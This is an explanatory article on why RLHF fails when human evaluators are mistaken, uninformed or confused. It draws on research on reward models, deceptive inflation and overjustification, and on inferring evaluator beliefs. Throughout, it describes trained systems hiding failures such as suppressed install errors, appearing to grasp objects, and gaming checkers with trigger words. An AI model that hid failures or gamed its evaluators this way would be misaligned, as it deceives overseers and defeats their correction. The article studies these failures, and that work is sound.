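# Why human feedback becomes a bottleneck when evaluators are mistaken or confused

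## How human judgement becomes a training signal, and how it can be mistaken

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for goals that they cannot write down as a formula but expect people to recognise on sight, such as a helpful answer or a fair summary. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the method's flaws, describes RLHF as the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time. Human evaluators compare or rate outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their verdicts. Further training then pushes the system towards outputs for which the reward model predicts approval. The method therefore depends on evaluators judging the outputs correctly.

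In an early failure, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with evaluators judging its attempts from video. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, where it only appeared to be grasping it. Even careful evaluators could have made this mistake, because a hand holding a ball and a hand in front of one can look the same from a single camera angle. The researchers fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines into the scene to help evaluators estimate depth, according to OpenAI's blog post about the case, *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

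### From a comparison to a changed model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the technical account of that work, and most later versions follow its three steps.

The training signal starts with an evaluator comparing two clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. The evaluator marks one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare, in which case the algorithm discards it. The contractors who did this work had a one- or two-sentence description of the task and spent an average of three to five seconds on each pair.

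Next, the researchers fit the reward model. It gives every moment of behaviour a number and adds the numbers up over the clip. If the two clips have totals R₁ and R₂, the model's predicted probability that the evaluator prefers clip 1 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of one beating the other. In the Bradley–Terry model, equal totals give each option a 50% probability of being chosen, a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

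Finally, the system trains against the reward model by trial and error, and behaviour that raises the total predicted reward becomes more frequent. New clips go back to the evaluators, and the cycle repeats. OpenAI's simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took one person less than an hour, and about 70 hours of simulated practice. Across the experiments, evaluators gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did, and the reward model substituted for their judgement on the rest.

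For a language model, evaluators compare two written answers instead of two clips. The reward model is usually a language model too, modified to output one number for a whole answer, as the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Developers also add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Casper and colleagues note that without it, language models often learn to write nonsense. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, still presents these steps as the standard pipeline.

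An output's quality, the evaluator's judgement of that quality, and the reward model's prediction of that judgement are easily confused. Training directly optimizes only the prediction. Errors can arise when the evaluator misjudges the output or when the reward model mispredicts the evaluator's judgement, and the two kinds of error have different remedies.

A reward model's predictions can differ from the human judgements it was trained to predict. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, their agent for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys. The reward model had captured only part of what the game rewards. Gathering comparisons throughout training guards against this, because evaluators eventually see the long volleys and can judge them worse than other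 play.

The judgement can also differ from what is good. New comparisons from the same camera would not have fixed the robot hand's training, because a reward model that predicted the evaluators perfectly would still have given the hovering hand a high score. Casper and colleagues make the general point that developers train reward models on approval, so a system can exploit any difference between what is good and what people rate as good. Developers mostly test a reward model by training a system on it and asking people to rate the results. If the evaluators share an error, it affects these ratings too, and the test does not reveal it.

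### Four sources of wrong feedback

Someone choosing between two houses can go wrong in each of the ways that matter here.

An evaluator may write her score in the wrong column. Random slips like this can favour either output, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming a 10% chance that any given answer was random. With enough judgements, they tend to average out. If each of 25 evaluators independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better output, their majority chooses it about 85% of the time. The Atari experiments in the 2017 paper are fairly consistent with this. On most games, human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of error-free labels computed from the game score, and they often matched error-free sets that were 40% smaller. The researchers suggested that human error, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling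 might explain the shortfall. Some careless mistakes are not random, however. Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators paid per item have reason to cut corners, and that the same instructions can bias many people in the same direction, for instance towards evasive answers when the task is to pick text that breaks no rules.

The buyer may visit on a dry day, when there is no way to see that the roof leaks. This is missing information, or partial observability, and Casper and colleagues put the robot hand in this category. An evaluator who knows that something is missing can ask for another view or decline to answer, but one who does not know will answer anyway, and the resulting error is systematic. The survey gives a numerical example. Evaluators always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the other 60%, when they overlook its merit. A therefore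 wins 60% of comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those choices places A about 0.4 points above B, even though evaluators value B at 4 on average. A million more comparisons would make the 0.4 estimate more precise but would not change the ranking.

The buyer might instead see fresh paint on the cellar wall and wrongly conclude that the owner has cured the damp. She now has a false belief. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, interpret the robot hand example the same way. On their reading, evaluators sometimes believed that the hand was holding the ball and rewarded it for that. This is compatible with the other reading, since the missing depth information could lead to the false belief, which then led to the rating. One could add depth cues, but the false belief also suggests the fix Lang and Forré propose, which is to try to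 work out what the evaluator believed and treat the praise as feedback on that. False beliefs can also arise when evaluators see everything relevant. An evaluator who holds a common misconception will mark down an answer that contradicts it, however long she looks.

The remaining case is confusion. The buyer has two engineers' reports on the foundations, understands neither, and prefers the house whose report has the tidier layout. Her preference does not depend on the condition of the foundations, even though nothing is hidden from her and she may hold no particular false belief about them. Lang and Forré give the example of a person who can read an attempted mathematical proof from end to end but lacks the competence to say whether it is correct. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the more ordinary example of people who judge code written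 by a model but cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

Mistaken human judgements probably hindered training in one of the 2017 experiments. In the game Qbert, an agent trained on error-free labels eventually came close to the level of ordinary training on the game's score. An agent trained on 5,500 comparisons from real people never learned to beat the first level. The researchers suggested that short Qbert clips "can be confusing and difficult to evaluate", but they did not test this.

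When confused evaluators all rely on the same cue, their errors can become systematic. If they guessed at random instead, their judgements would cancel out and do little harm beyond wasted effort. AISI's agenda notes that non-experts can judge an expert's message by its tone, confidence or crispness. Such cues are sometimes informative, but a system in training can also learn to produce them. Casper and colleagues report that language models trained with RLHF can sound confident while wrong, and that this can earn them better ratings.

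False belief and confusion are the hardest causes of error for evaluators to notice in themselves. An evaluator usually catches a slip when she looks again, and she can sometimes see that her view is blocked. But if she wrongly believes that the hand has the ball, her belief seems just as sound to her as a correct one would, so nothing prompts her to check. A confused evaluator often can't tell that her judgement is groundless because she lacks the same knowledge she would need to judge well. Experiments are needed to find out how often people notice these errors. The training data is little help because it contains only two outputs and a choice, and a mistaken choice looks like any other.

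### When judgement is the limit

Human feedback becomes a bottleneck when evaluators' judgement limits the result, so that more ratings or a more capable model no longer improve it. More ratings bring the reward model closer to what evaluators think, and a more capable model gets better at producing what they approve of. Both help as long as evaluators approve of the better outputs. When they don't, greater capability may make matters worse. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which reward hacking (scoring well on the reward while failing at the intended goal) became more likely as the trained systems grew more capable.

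How well human feedback works depends on the task and on who is judging it. A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to specify. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, and the resulting flip was less elegant than the one trained on an hour of feedback. In the driving game Enduro, evaluators gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent trained on their feedback beat the one trained on the game's own score. Fuzzy tasks are harder to judge because they lack clear criteria of success, and competent people may disagree about them. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concludes that training directly on feedback is not sufficient for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, because on those tasks "human approval does not indicate correctness".

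Other training methods inherit the limit, by different routes:

- Ratings carry the verdict into training without any comparison. Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, in *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback methods, describe translation systems trained on one to five stars, and five stars for a fluent mistranslation reinforce the mistranslation. Direct preference optimisation, a newer technique that does without a separate reward model, still learns from people's choices between answers.
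- Demonstrations require somebody who can produce a good answer, or who can at least pick one out. OpenAI trained its model text-davinci-002 on human demonstrations together with the model outputs that had received the highest possible rating, so mistaken top ratings would have become examples to imitate.
- Written rules move the judgement to an earlier stage. Someone has to choose the rules and foresee what they will reward, and in some systems people also decide whether each output complies. In the words of *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), written principles, like reward models and preference data, shift the problem "to the specification itself".
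- AI judges that learned from human verdicts can repeat the errors in those verdicts on a much larger scale. In constitutional AI, a model assesses outputs against written principles, which cuts down the rating work but leaves people to write the principles. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, include it among the methods that human judgement informs, and hold that present oversight as a whole "bottoms out in human judgement".

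In their 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues called a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They classed simple mistakes and partial observability as tractable. They classed as fundamental people's inability to evaluate difficult work even with full information and ample time, and the fact that systems can mislead them. They said that the line between the groups is soft, and the sorting is their considered opinion rather than a result. It does fit the robot hand example, where adding a few white lines to the screen was enough to fix the problem, while no comparable addition would help someone judge a proof that she cannot follow.

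By 2026 the emphasis had moved towards the evaluators. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues name five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased judgements that shift with context, plural values that people argue over, limited attention and capacity to review outputs, limited counterfactual reasoning (working out what would have happened otherwise), and limited expertise to verify outputs. Plural values differ from the other four because two evaluators who want different things can disagree without either being mistaken. The data does not distinguish such disagreements from mistakes. Casper and colleagues report agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three large feedback projects, among evaluators or between evaluators and researchers, but these rates do not separate slips and misunderstandings from differences of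 taste.

Psychologists have long studied biases in human judgement. In *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues mention that an irrelevant third option can change which of two options people prefer, that an arbitrary number can pull their estimates towards it, and that people often stop searching at the first acceptable answer. They assert that the same biases contaminate the feedback used to train commercial AI systems, but also say that researchers have rarely applied this literature to judgements of open-ended text, so the size of the effect there is mostly unknown.

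In its agenda, AISI sets contested values aside by assuming that each output has a quality someone could in theory know. It then asks how to reward good outputs when evaluators know less than the model. Its suggestions include pooling several people's verdicts and giving more weight to confident ones. Pooling helps to the extent that people err independently. Weighting by confidence helps only if mistaken evaluators are less sure than correct ones, and an evaluator with a false belief may be entirely sure.

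## What a false belief does to the learned reward

An evaluator who is sure of something false gives the same kind of feedback as one who is sure of something true, and the usual training algorithm treats both the same way. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) derives mathematically what RLHF learns in that case. Earlier theory assumed that evaluators see everything the system does. If they do, and they make unlimited comparisons, their choices reveal the value of every possible course of events up to a constant, which is enough to find the best behaviour. The paper changes just this assumption, so that the evaluator sees only part of what happened and fills in the rest with a belief.

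### The value the evaluator believes in

Suppose an AI system installs software and the evaluator reads only the log file. Call everything that actually happened in one run s, and its true value G(s). The evaluator sees an observation o, here the log. She then assigns a probability B(s | o) to each course of events that she thinks could lie behind it. The value she expects is the average of the true values, weighted by those probabilities:

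V(o) = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

When she compares two runs, she chooses by these expected values:

P(run 1 preferred) = exp(βV(o₁)) / (exp(βV(o₁)) + exp(βV(o₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with believed value in place of actual value. The number β sets how consistently she picks the option she values more.

The belief can be any set of probabilities that adds up to one, so the evaluator doesn't have to reason well. The formula therefore also covers someone who sees the whole record and misreads it. It fits confusion less well, because a confused evaluator may have no definite probabilities. Lang and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In complex settings, people form beliefs about a few features of what happened rather than the whole course of events.

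The learning algorithm knows nothing about B. It assumes that the evaluator judged the runs themselves, and it looks for a score Ĝ(s) that explains her choices. Dividing the probability that she prefers run 1 by the probability that she prefers run 2, and taking the logarithm, gives

β(V(o₁) − V(o₂))

The algorithm takes the same quantity to be

β(Ĝ(s₁) − Ĝ(s₂))

The two can agree for every pair of runs only if Ĝ(s) equals V(o) plus a constant, where o is what the evaluator sees when s happens. So the reward model learns to score each run by the value the evaluator believes it had.

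Training then searches for the policy (the rule by which the system acts) with the highest average score. Lang and colleagues write J for a policy's true average value and J_obs for its average believed value. RLHF maximises J_obs, and they note that direct preference optimisation does too.

### An invented example

The numbers are made up to keep the arithmetic simple. A successful installation is worth 1 and a failed one is worth 0. The evaluator takes an error message as proof of failure, so she values it at 0. She thinks a clean log means a 90% chance of success, so she values it at 0.9. Training can lead to any of three policies.

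- Policy A succeeds 80% of the time and shows every failure. Its true value is 0.80. The evaluator sees a clean log in 80% of runs and credits each with 0.9, which makes its believed value 0.72.
- Policy B succeeds 60% of the time and hides its failures by suppressing the error messages. Its true value is 0.60, but the log is always clean, so its believed value is 0.90.
- Policy C is A with a detailed log. The extra text costs 0.05 per run, because someone has to read it, and it convinces the evaluator of each success. Its true value and its believed value are both 0.75.

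Training ranks them B, C, A. The true order is A, C, B.

The reversal comes from how the evaluator judges failed runs. An open failure under A and a hidden failure under B are both worth 0. With β set to 1, she prefers the hidden failure 71% of the time, so the reward model scores it 0.9 points higher.

A more suspicious evaluator would not fix this. If she thought a clean log meant success less than 75% of the time, C would take the lead from B, but A cannot come first at any level of suspicion. Let x be the score for a clean log and y the score for an error message. A earns 0.8x + 0.2y and B earns x, so A beats B only when y is greater than x, meaning that evaluators prefer error messages to clean logs. The best strategy would then be to fail openly every time.

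Her 90% belief could also have been well calibrated when she formed it. If four in five of the runs she had seen came from A and the rest from B, about 90% of those with clean logs would have succeeded. Training on her choices would still favour B. Once the system behaves like B, only 60% of runs with clean logs succeed, so training has made her belief false.

At that point her feedback can no longer improve the installations. A policy that installed nothing and left a clean log would have the same believed value as B, 0.90, although its true value would be 0.

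### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues describe such failures with two measures. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its believed value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. Its underestimation error is the amount by which the true value exceeds the believed one, or zero. Averaging each over all the runs a policy produces gives these figures for the example:

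| Policy | True value | Believed value | Average overestimation | Average underestimation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: shows failures | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.08 |
| B: hides failures | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| C: detailed log | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |

Both of their definitions compare a policy with a reference policy, normally the one that is truly best.

A policy shows **deceptive inflation** if its average overestimation error and its believed value are both higher than the reference policy's. B does this relative to A. The robot hand that only seemed to hold the ball would be a physical example. The definition does not depend on what the system intends.

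A policy shows **overjustification** if its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's. C does this relative to A. It leaves the evaluator better informed, but the improvement isn't worth the loss in true value. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going over last week's work in detail, which leaves no time to plan the next steps. In the example, the evaluator's doubt about clean logs lowers A's score by 0.08, so training would favour any detailed log that removed the doubt and reduced true value by less than 0.08, even though A's successes were real.

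The main theorem applies when RLHF selects a policy that is best by believed value but not by true value. Compared with a policy that is best by true value but not by believed value, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof uses the fact that, for any policy, average overestimation minus average underestimation equals believed value minus true value. In the example, this difference is −0.08 for A, 0.30 for B and 0 for C. The policy RLHF selects has a higher believed value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its difference must be larger. That is possible only if overestimation is higher or underestimation is lower. Higher overestimation together with higher believed value is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with lower true value is overjustification.

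The result follows directly from the definitions, so it is best understood as a classification of failures. It doesn't show how often RLHF selects a bad policy or how much worse that policy is. The categories also overlap, and their names don't always fit. B also counts as overjustification relative to A because its underestimation error is 0.06 and A's is 0.08, even though B explains nothing. Its underestimation is lower only because it has fewer successes for the evaluator to undervalue.

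The theorem also rests on several assumptions:

- Each course of events always produces the same observation. Different events may still look alike.
- There is one evaluator with fixed values, who chooses according to the formula above.
- The algorithm has unlimited comparisons, can give any run any score, and takes no account of what the evaluator couldn't see.
- Training finds the policy with the highest believed value.
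- The evaluator's observations depend on what happened and not directly on what the system chooses to tell her.

Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators calculate expected values. They concede that real evaluators do not, but they consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. They support this with an example in which no pattern of evaluator choices would lead training to select the best action. Two outcomes look identical but one is better, and the action that aims for the better one occasionally leads to a third outcome that looks different. If evaluators favour the shared appearance, training selects the action that leads to the worse of the two, because that action produces the shared appearance every time. If they favour the third outcome, training selects an action that aims for it instead.

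The last assumption leaves out a potentially serious problem. Lang and colleagues imagine a system that manages someone's assets and assures her they are growing when they are not. A system that reports on its own work can influence the evaluator's belief more directly than a system that can only tidy a log.

### How much suspicion would help

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs compute on a graphics card. The agent can also add an instruction that discards any error message. Installing the drivers is worth 1, a working CUDA installation adds 10, and a failed one subtracts 5. Hiding the failure subtracts a further r, because the evaluator would object to it if she knew.

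If CUDA doesn't appear in the log, the agent may have stopped after installing the drivers, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. When the installation succeeds more than a third of the time, the best policy is to attempt it with ordinary logging. RLHF selects that policy only if the evaluator thinks the probability that such a log hides a failure is above 5 / (5 + r), where r is her penalty for concealment. Below that threshold, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. The threshold is about 83% when the penalty is 1 and 50% when it is 5.

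When the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, the agent should stop after the drivers, and the same suspicion becomes harmful. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure assigns the honest agent's silent log a value of −4.4, although its true value is 1. Openly attempting the installation with a 10% chance of success is worth −2.5 on average, and she can see that. RLHF therefore selects a policy that attempts installations that will probably fail, because an open attempt shows that the agent isn't hiding anything. As long as success is possible at all, no level of suspicion leads RLHF to the best policy in this case.

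In a second example, the agent has to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. The installation is silent unless the agent asks for a verbose log, which the evaluator would rather not read. If she tends to assume that silence means success, RLHF selects an agent that skips the installation and gets the credit anyway. If she tends to doubt it, RLHF selects an agent that asks for the log. The best policy is to install NumPy quietly, but RLHF doesn't select it in either case, just as it doesn't select A in the invented example.

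Lang and colleagues checked these predictions in small simulations with a synthetic evaluator. The switching point matched the theory exactly in the CUDA example and in all but four settings of the NumPy example. These results confirm the mathematics, but because the evaluator was synthetic, they aren't evidence about how people read logs.

### Random error

The results look very different when evaluators see everything but make random slips. Suppose an evaluator who can see whether each installation worked compares one run of A with one run of B. She picks a success over a failure and tosses a coin if both runs turned out the same. She will choose A's run 60% of the time. Now flip each of her answers with probability 20%. A still wins 56% of comparisons:

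0.60 × 0.80 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.56

A majority of 101 such comparisons favours A about 89% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 does so more than 99.9% of the time. Flipping a share ε of the answers multiplies the better option's lead over 50% by 1 − 2ε. If 20% are flipped, the lead shrinks to six tenths of its size, so evaluators need roughly 2.8 times as many comparisons to be equally sure which option is better. The ranking stays the same as long as fewer than half the answers are flipped.

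An evaluator who sees only the logs and makes no slips also produces a 60% majority, but for B. B's log is always clean and A's is clean 80% of the time, so B wins outright in 20% of comparisons and wins half of the remaining 80% by coin toss. More data makes training more likely to learn the wrong order, because the chance that the majority favours A falls from 40% with one comparison to about 2% with 101 and practically zero with 1,001.

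Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, give the corresponding formula for yes-or-no verdicts in a review of 58 studies. Their subject is automatic checkers, the programs and models that score answers in place of people, but the algebra is the same. If a checker wrongly approves bad outputs at one fixed rate and wrongly rejects good ones at another, then

average reward = wrong-approval rate + (1 − wrong-approval rate − wrong-rejection rate) × correct reward

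With both rates at 20%, a good output earns 0.8 on average and a bad one 0.2. Policy A would earn 0.68 and policy B 0.56, so A would still correctly rank higher, but by less than the true gap.

This holds only if the error rates don't depend on what the output looks like, but the log reader's do. Suppose she approves each run with probability equal to her believed value. Under A she never approves a failure and rejects 10% of successes, so the factor in brackets is 0.9. Under B she approves 90% of failures and still rejects 10% of successes, so the factor is zero and her verdicts on B's runs are unrelated to whether the installation worked.

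Checking her accuracy before training would not reveal the danger, because she overestimates the system only after training leads it to behave like B. If the system starts out behaving like A, an auditor who compared her judgements with the facts would find that every clean log she trusted came from a real success, and she would look slightly too strict.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich (2026) compared random and systematic error in training. They trained language models on sums with several decimal numbers and built errors into the program that checked the answers. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and systematic if it depends on the question or on what the model wrote. Moderate random error slowed learning but made little difference to final accuracy.

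Checkers that systematically approved wrong answers did lasting damage. One checker accepted any response that contained the word "Certainly", and another accepted any response that contained "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error. The model trained with the "Certainly" error usually put the word before a genuine calculation. The model trained with the "python" error learned to write something that looked like program code, followed by an arbitrary number presented as the code's output. A third checker accepted answers that were close to correct. By about the fiftieth training step it was approving almost every wrong answer, and progress stopped. Egashira and colleagues found that a checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these outcomes occurred.

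Systematically rejecting correct answers did much less harm. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the models stopped using that format and still reached similar accuracy. This resembles the detailed log in policy C, except that the models lost almost no accuracy by avoiding the evaluator's underestimation.

These experiments used programs as judges, so they can't show how large the effect would be with people. But the same effect can occur whenever an evaluator's errors depend on something the system can learn to produce, as they do when the evaluator trusts clean logs.

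Reward models can tolerate only so much random error. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, a 2024 comparison of preference datasets, found that reward models performed about as well as before until 30–40% of the labels were flipped at random. Results from full training runs vary more. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which a model trained with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% without flips, while a different model collapsed at 30%. Flips also shrink large differences in reward more than small ones. If 20% of answers are flipped, no option can win more than 80% of its comparisons, so a disaster can look only moderately worse than a minor fault. A policy that avoids rare disasters could then score lower than one that doesn't.

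### When partial observability does no harm

Missing information matters only if it changes which policy ranks highest. Training ranks two policies correctly when the difference in their true values is larger than any advantage the worse one gains from the evaluator's misjudgement. Policy A is truly better than B by 0.20, but the evaluator overrates B by 0.30 and underrates A by 0.08, which gives B an advantage of 0.38. A is truly better than C by 0.05, but C's advantage is 0.08. Training therefore wrongly ranks both B and C above A.

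The order of the policies would not change if the evaluator undervalued them all by the same amount, or if her misjudgements were small compared with the relevant differences between policies. For example, if hiding failures were impossible and a detailed log carried a penalty of 0.10, she would still undervalue A's successes, but she would rank A first, with a believed value of 0.72 against 0.70 for C. In the CUDA example, a sufficiently suspicious evaluator causes no harm when the installation is worth attempting, although she still can't tell what a silent log means.

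Lang and colleagues also prove that believed value equals true value if the evaluator knows exactly which policy she is judging and how its environment works, and reasons perfectly from both. She would know that a clean log from A always means success and that one from B means success 60% of the time, so her average valuations would be correct, at 0.80 for A and 0.60 for B. She would still overvalue B's failures by 0.6 and undervalue its successes by 0.4, but these errors would cancel out on average. Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. An evaluator who already knew how often each policy succeeds could rank them without seeing any logs.

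Training hasn't necessarily gone wrong when evaluators misjudge a system's behaviour. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF selects the best available action even though the evaluator overrates or underrates it. In another of their cases, the selected action is better than she thinks but isn't the best, because the best action looks the same to her as a very bad one. An audit showing that the system did better than its evaluators believed would therefore not rule out that their feedback had steered it away from a better action.

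## Whether the error can be inferred and removed

An evaluator who praises a failed installation because its log was clean has still shown that she values installations that work. If developers knew what she believed when she gave the rating, they could treat her praise as praise for the working installation she thought she saw. Lang and Forré turn this idea into a mathematical procedure and derive the conditions under which it recovers her values.

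### Crediting the rating to the believed behaviour

Lang and Forré describe the evaluator's beliefs in terms of features, meaning high-level properties such as "this code is valid" or "this story is scary", instead of whole courses of events. Their belief model has four parts:

- the features that matter to the evaluator;
- how strongly each feature is really present in every possible run;
- how strongly she believes each feature is present in everything she is shown;
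- any limits that developers already know on what she could value.

The theory takes all four as known. The only unknown is how much she values each feature, and the same values appear in two sums:

true value of a run = sum over features of (true strength × value)

her rating = sum over features of (believed strength × value)

The procedure finds the values that explain her ratings, given her beliefs, then applies them to what really happened. In the installation example, the only feature is success. She rates a clean log 0.9 and believes it means a 90% chance of success, so a success must be worth 1 to her. Applying that value to the actual outcomes gives 0.80 for the policy that shows its failures and 0.60 for the one that hides them, which is the right order.

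The procedure can fail when the evaluator never notices a certain kind of fault. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, she rates four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Because she never believes she is looking at a vulnerability, her ratings don't show how much she minds vulnerabilities. A reward function that favors them fits her ratings as well as the correct one does.

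Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the evaluator does notice solves the problem, even though she still misjudges the other block. Suppose she gives 1 to the block with the missed vulnerability and −2 to an otherwise identical block where she spots it. She must therefore subtract 3 for a vulnerability, so the procedure can correct the mistaken rating from 1 to −2.

The evaluator's ratings determine the true value of every run if adding and subtracting the combinations of features she believes she has seen can reproduce the real features of every possible run. So she has to believe, at least sometimes, that each kind of fault is present, but she doesn't have to detect it reliably.

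When the condition holds, the procedure needs very little data. Lang and Forré recover a child's taste in stories, which depends on four features, from her ratings of four stories. Three ratings are enough if developers already know that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

### When an imperfect belief model is enough

Nobody has an exact list of the features in an evaluator's head, but Lang and Forré prove that a different belief model can replace the true one if it meets two requirements. First, it must "cover" the true model, meaning that for any values the evaluator might have, it can reproduce both her ratings and the true value of every run. Second, it must leave no ambiguity of its own.

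In one example, a robot hand should press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator sees the grid edge-on, so she can't tell a scene from its mirror image, but she also values the two equally. The developers' model treats all sixteen arrangements of hand and button as different, which she does not, but it requires mirror images to have equal value. With that requirement, her feedback is enough to recover her values. Without it, a reward could add a point for pressing the button in one arrangement and subtract a point for pressing it in the mirror image. The two would cancel out in every rating she gives, so no amount of feedback could rule this reward out. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the true one, but it also leaves more possibilities open.

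Covering is stricter than being approximately right, because the substitute has to reproduce the ratings and true values exactly. Lang and Forré leave a theory of approximate belief models to future work.

They also sketch an untested way to build a belief model from large AI models. The internal activity of a very capable model would represent what really happened, and that of a second model would represent what the evaluator thinks happened. Developers would fit a linear formula that predicts her ratings from the second model's activity, then score real runs by applying the same formula to the first model's activity.

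The second model is the most speculative part. If the evaluator only lacks information, developers can reuse the capable model and show it only what she saw. If she also lacks understanding, Lang and Forré suggest prompting the model to "think about the following input like a typical human evaluator", fine-tuning it to do so, or using an earlier, less capable version from its training. They acknowledge that a model can imitate a person's answers without imitating her beliefs internally. Researchers can sometimes read the truth of a statement from a model's internal activity even when its output is false. If the second model also internally represented facts that the evaluator had missed, the formula would attribute her ratings to the wrong things.

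The proposal also depends on the capable model getting the facts right. Learning that an evaluator values correct proofs does not help to score a proof unless some part of the system can check whether the proof is correct.

### Different values and beliefs can explain the same ratings

All this assumes that developers know the evaluator's beliefs. If they have only her ratings, they must infer her beliefs and values together, and many combinations fit the ratings equally well. Each row of this table gives a possible reason for rating every clean log 0.9 and every error message 0. Policy A again succeeds 80% of the time and shows its failures, while policy B succeeds 60% of the time and hides them.

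| What she values | What she believes | Value of A to her | Value of B to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working installations, at 1 each | A clean log means a 90% chance of success, and an error message means failure | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Clean logs for their own sake, at 0.9 each | Anything | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| Failed installations, at 1 each | A clean log means a 90% chance of failure, and an error message means success | 0.20 | 0.40 |

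More ratings of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because all three evaluators would give the same ratings. Training should favour A if the first explanation is right and B if either of the others is.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her values, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and contains all her biases and errors. Even if an observer knew exactly what she would do in every situation, her behaviour would be compatible with any values, because for any values there is a planner that ignores them and produces the same behaviour. An AI system that acts on its best guess about her values could therefore produce results that are very bad according to her real ones.

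An obvious response is to prefer the simplest explanation, since a person who secretly wants her software to fail seems contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the values and the planner, and show that this doesn't help. Any explanation that fits must be enough to generate the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Several absurd explanations are barely longer than that description:

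- She values nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- She values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and always does what she values most.
- She hates everything she does, and always picks what she hates most.

A preference for simplicity also can't distinguish a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour from its opposite. The sensible explanation might be that she pursues her goals with a few biases. The opposite explanation reverses her goals and has the planner pursue the reverse of whatever goals it is given. Both produce the same behaviour, and the second program is longer only by the instructions for the two reversals.

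Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would favour the absurd ones. They argue that a sensible explanation has to state how strong each bias is in each situation, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people disagree across cultures, and even with themselves, about what counts as a mistake. Their results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the correct explanation is very short. The problem of reversed goals remains even if the conjecture is false.

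People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. They suggest looking for a minimal set of assumptions and learning the rest from data. Lang and Forré's belief model is an assumption of this kind. Such a model is useful only if it is easier to know than the values it is meant to reveal. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature called "goodness" would always fit, but developers could specify it only if they already knew the evaluator's values.

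Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, made a related argument in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He argued that even with unlimited computing power and a complete list of what a person would do in any situation, it would be hard to find any reasonable account of what she wants. Doing so requires a model of her mistakes, and predicting her more accurately does not provide one. In the installation example, a perfect predictor of the evaluator's ratings would predict 0.9 for every clean log, whichever row of the table is true. To do better than the evaluator, a system must know which parts of her behaviour she would regard as errors.

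We can dismiss the third row of the table by common sense, but the first two are harder to separate because a real evaluator may value both success and tidiness. A is better for her than B only if she values a working installation more than a clean log, and we can't tell whether she does just by assuming that she isn't perverse.

### The cost of a slightly wrong model

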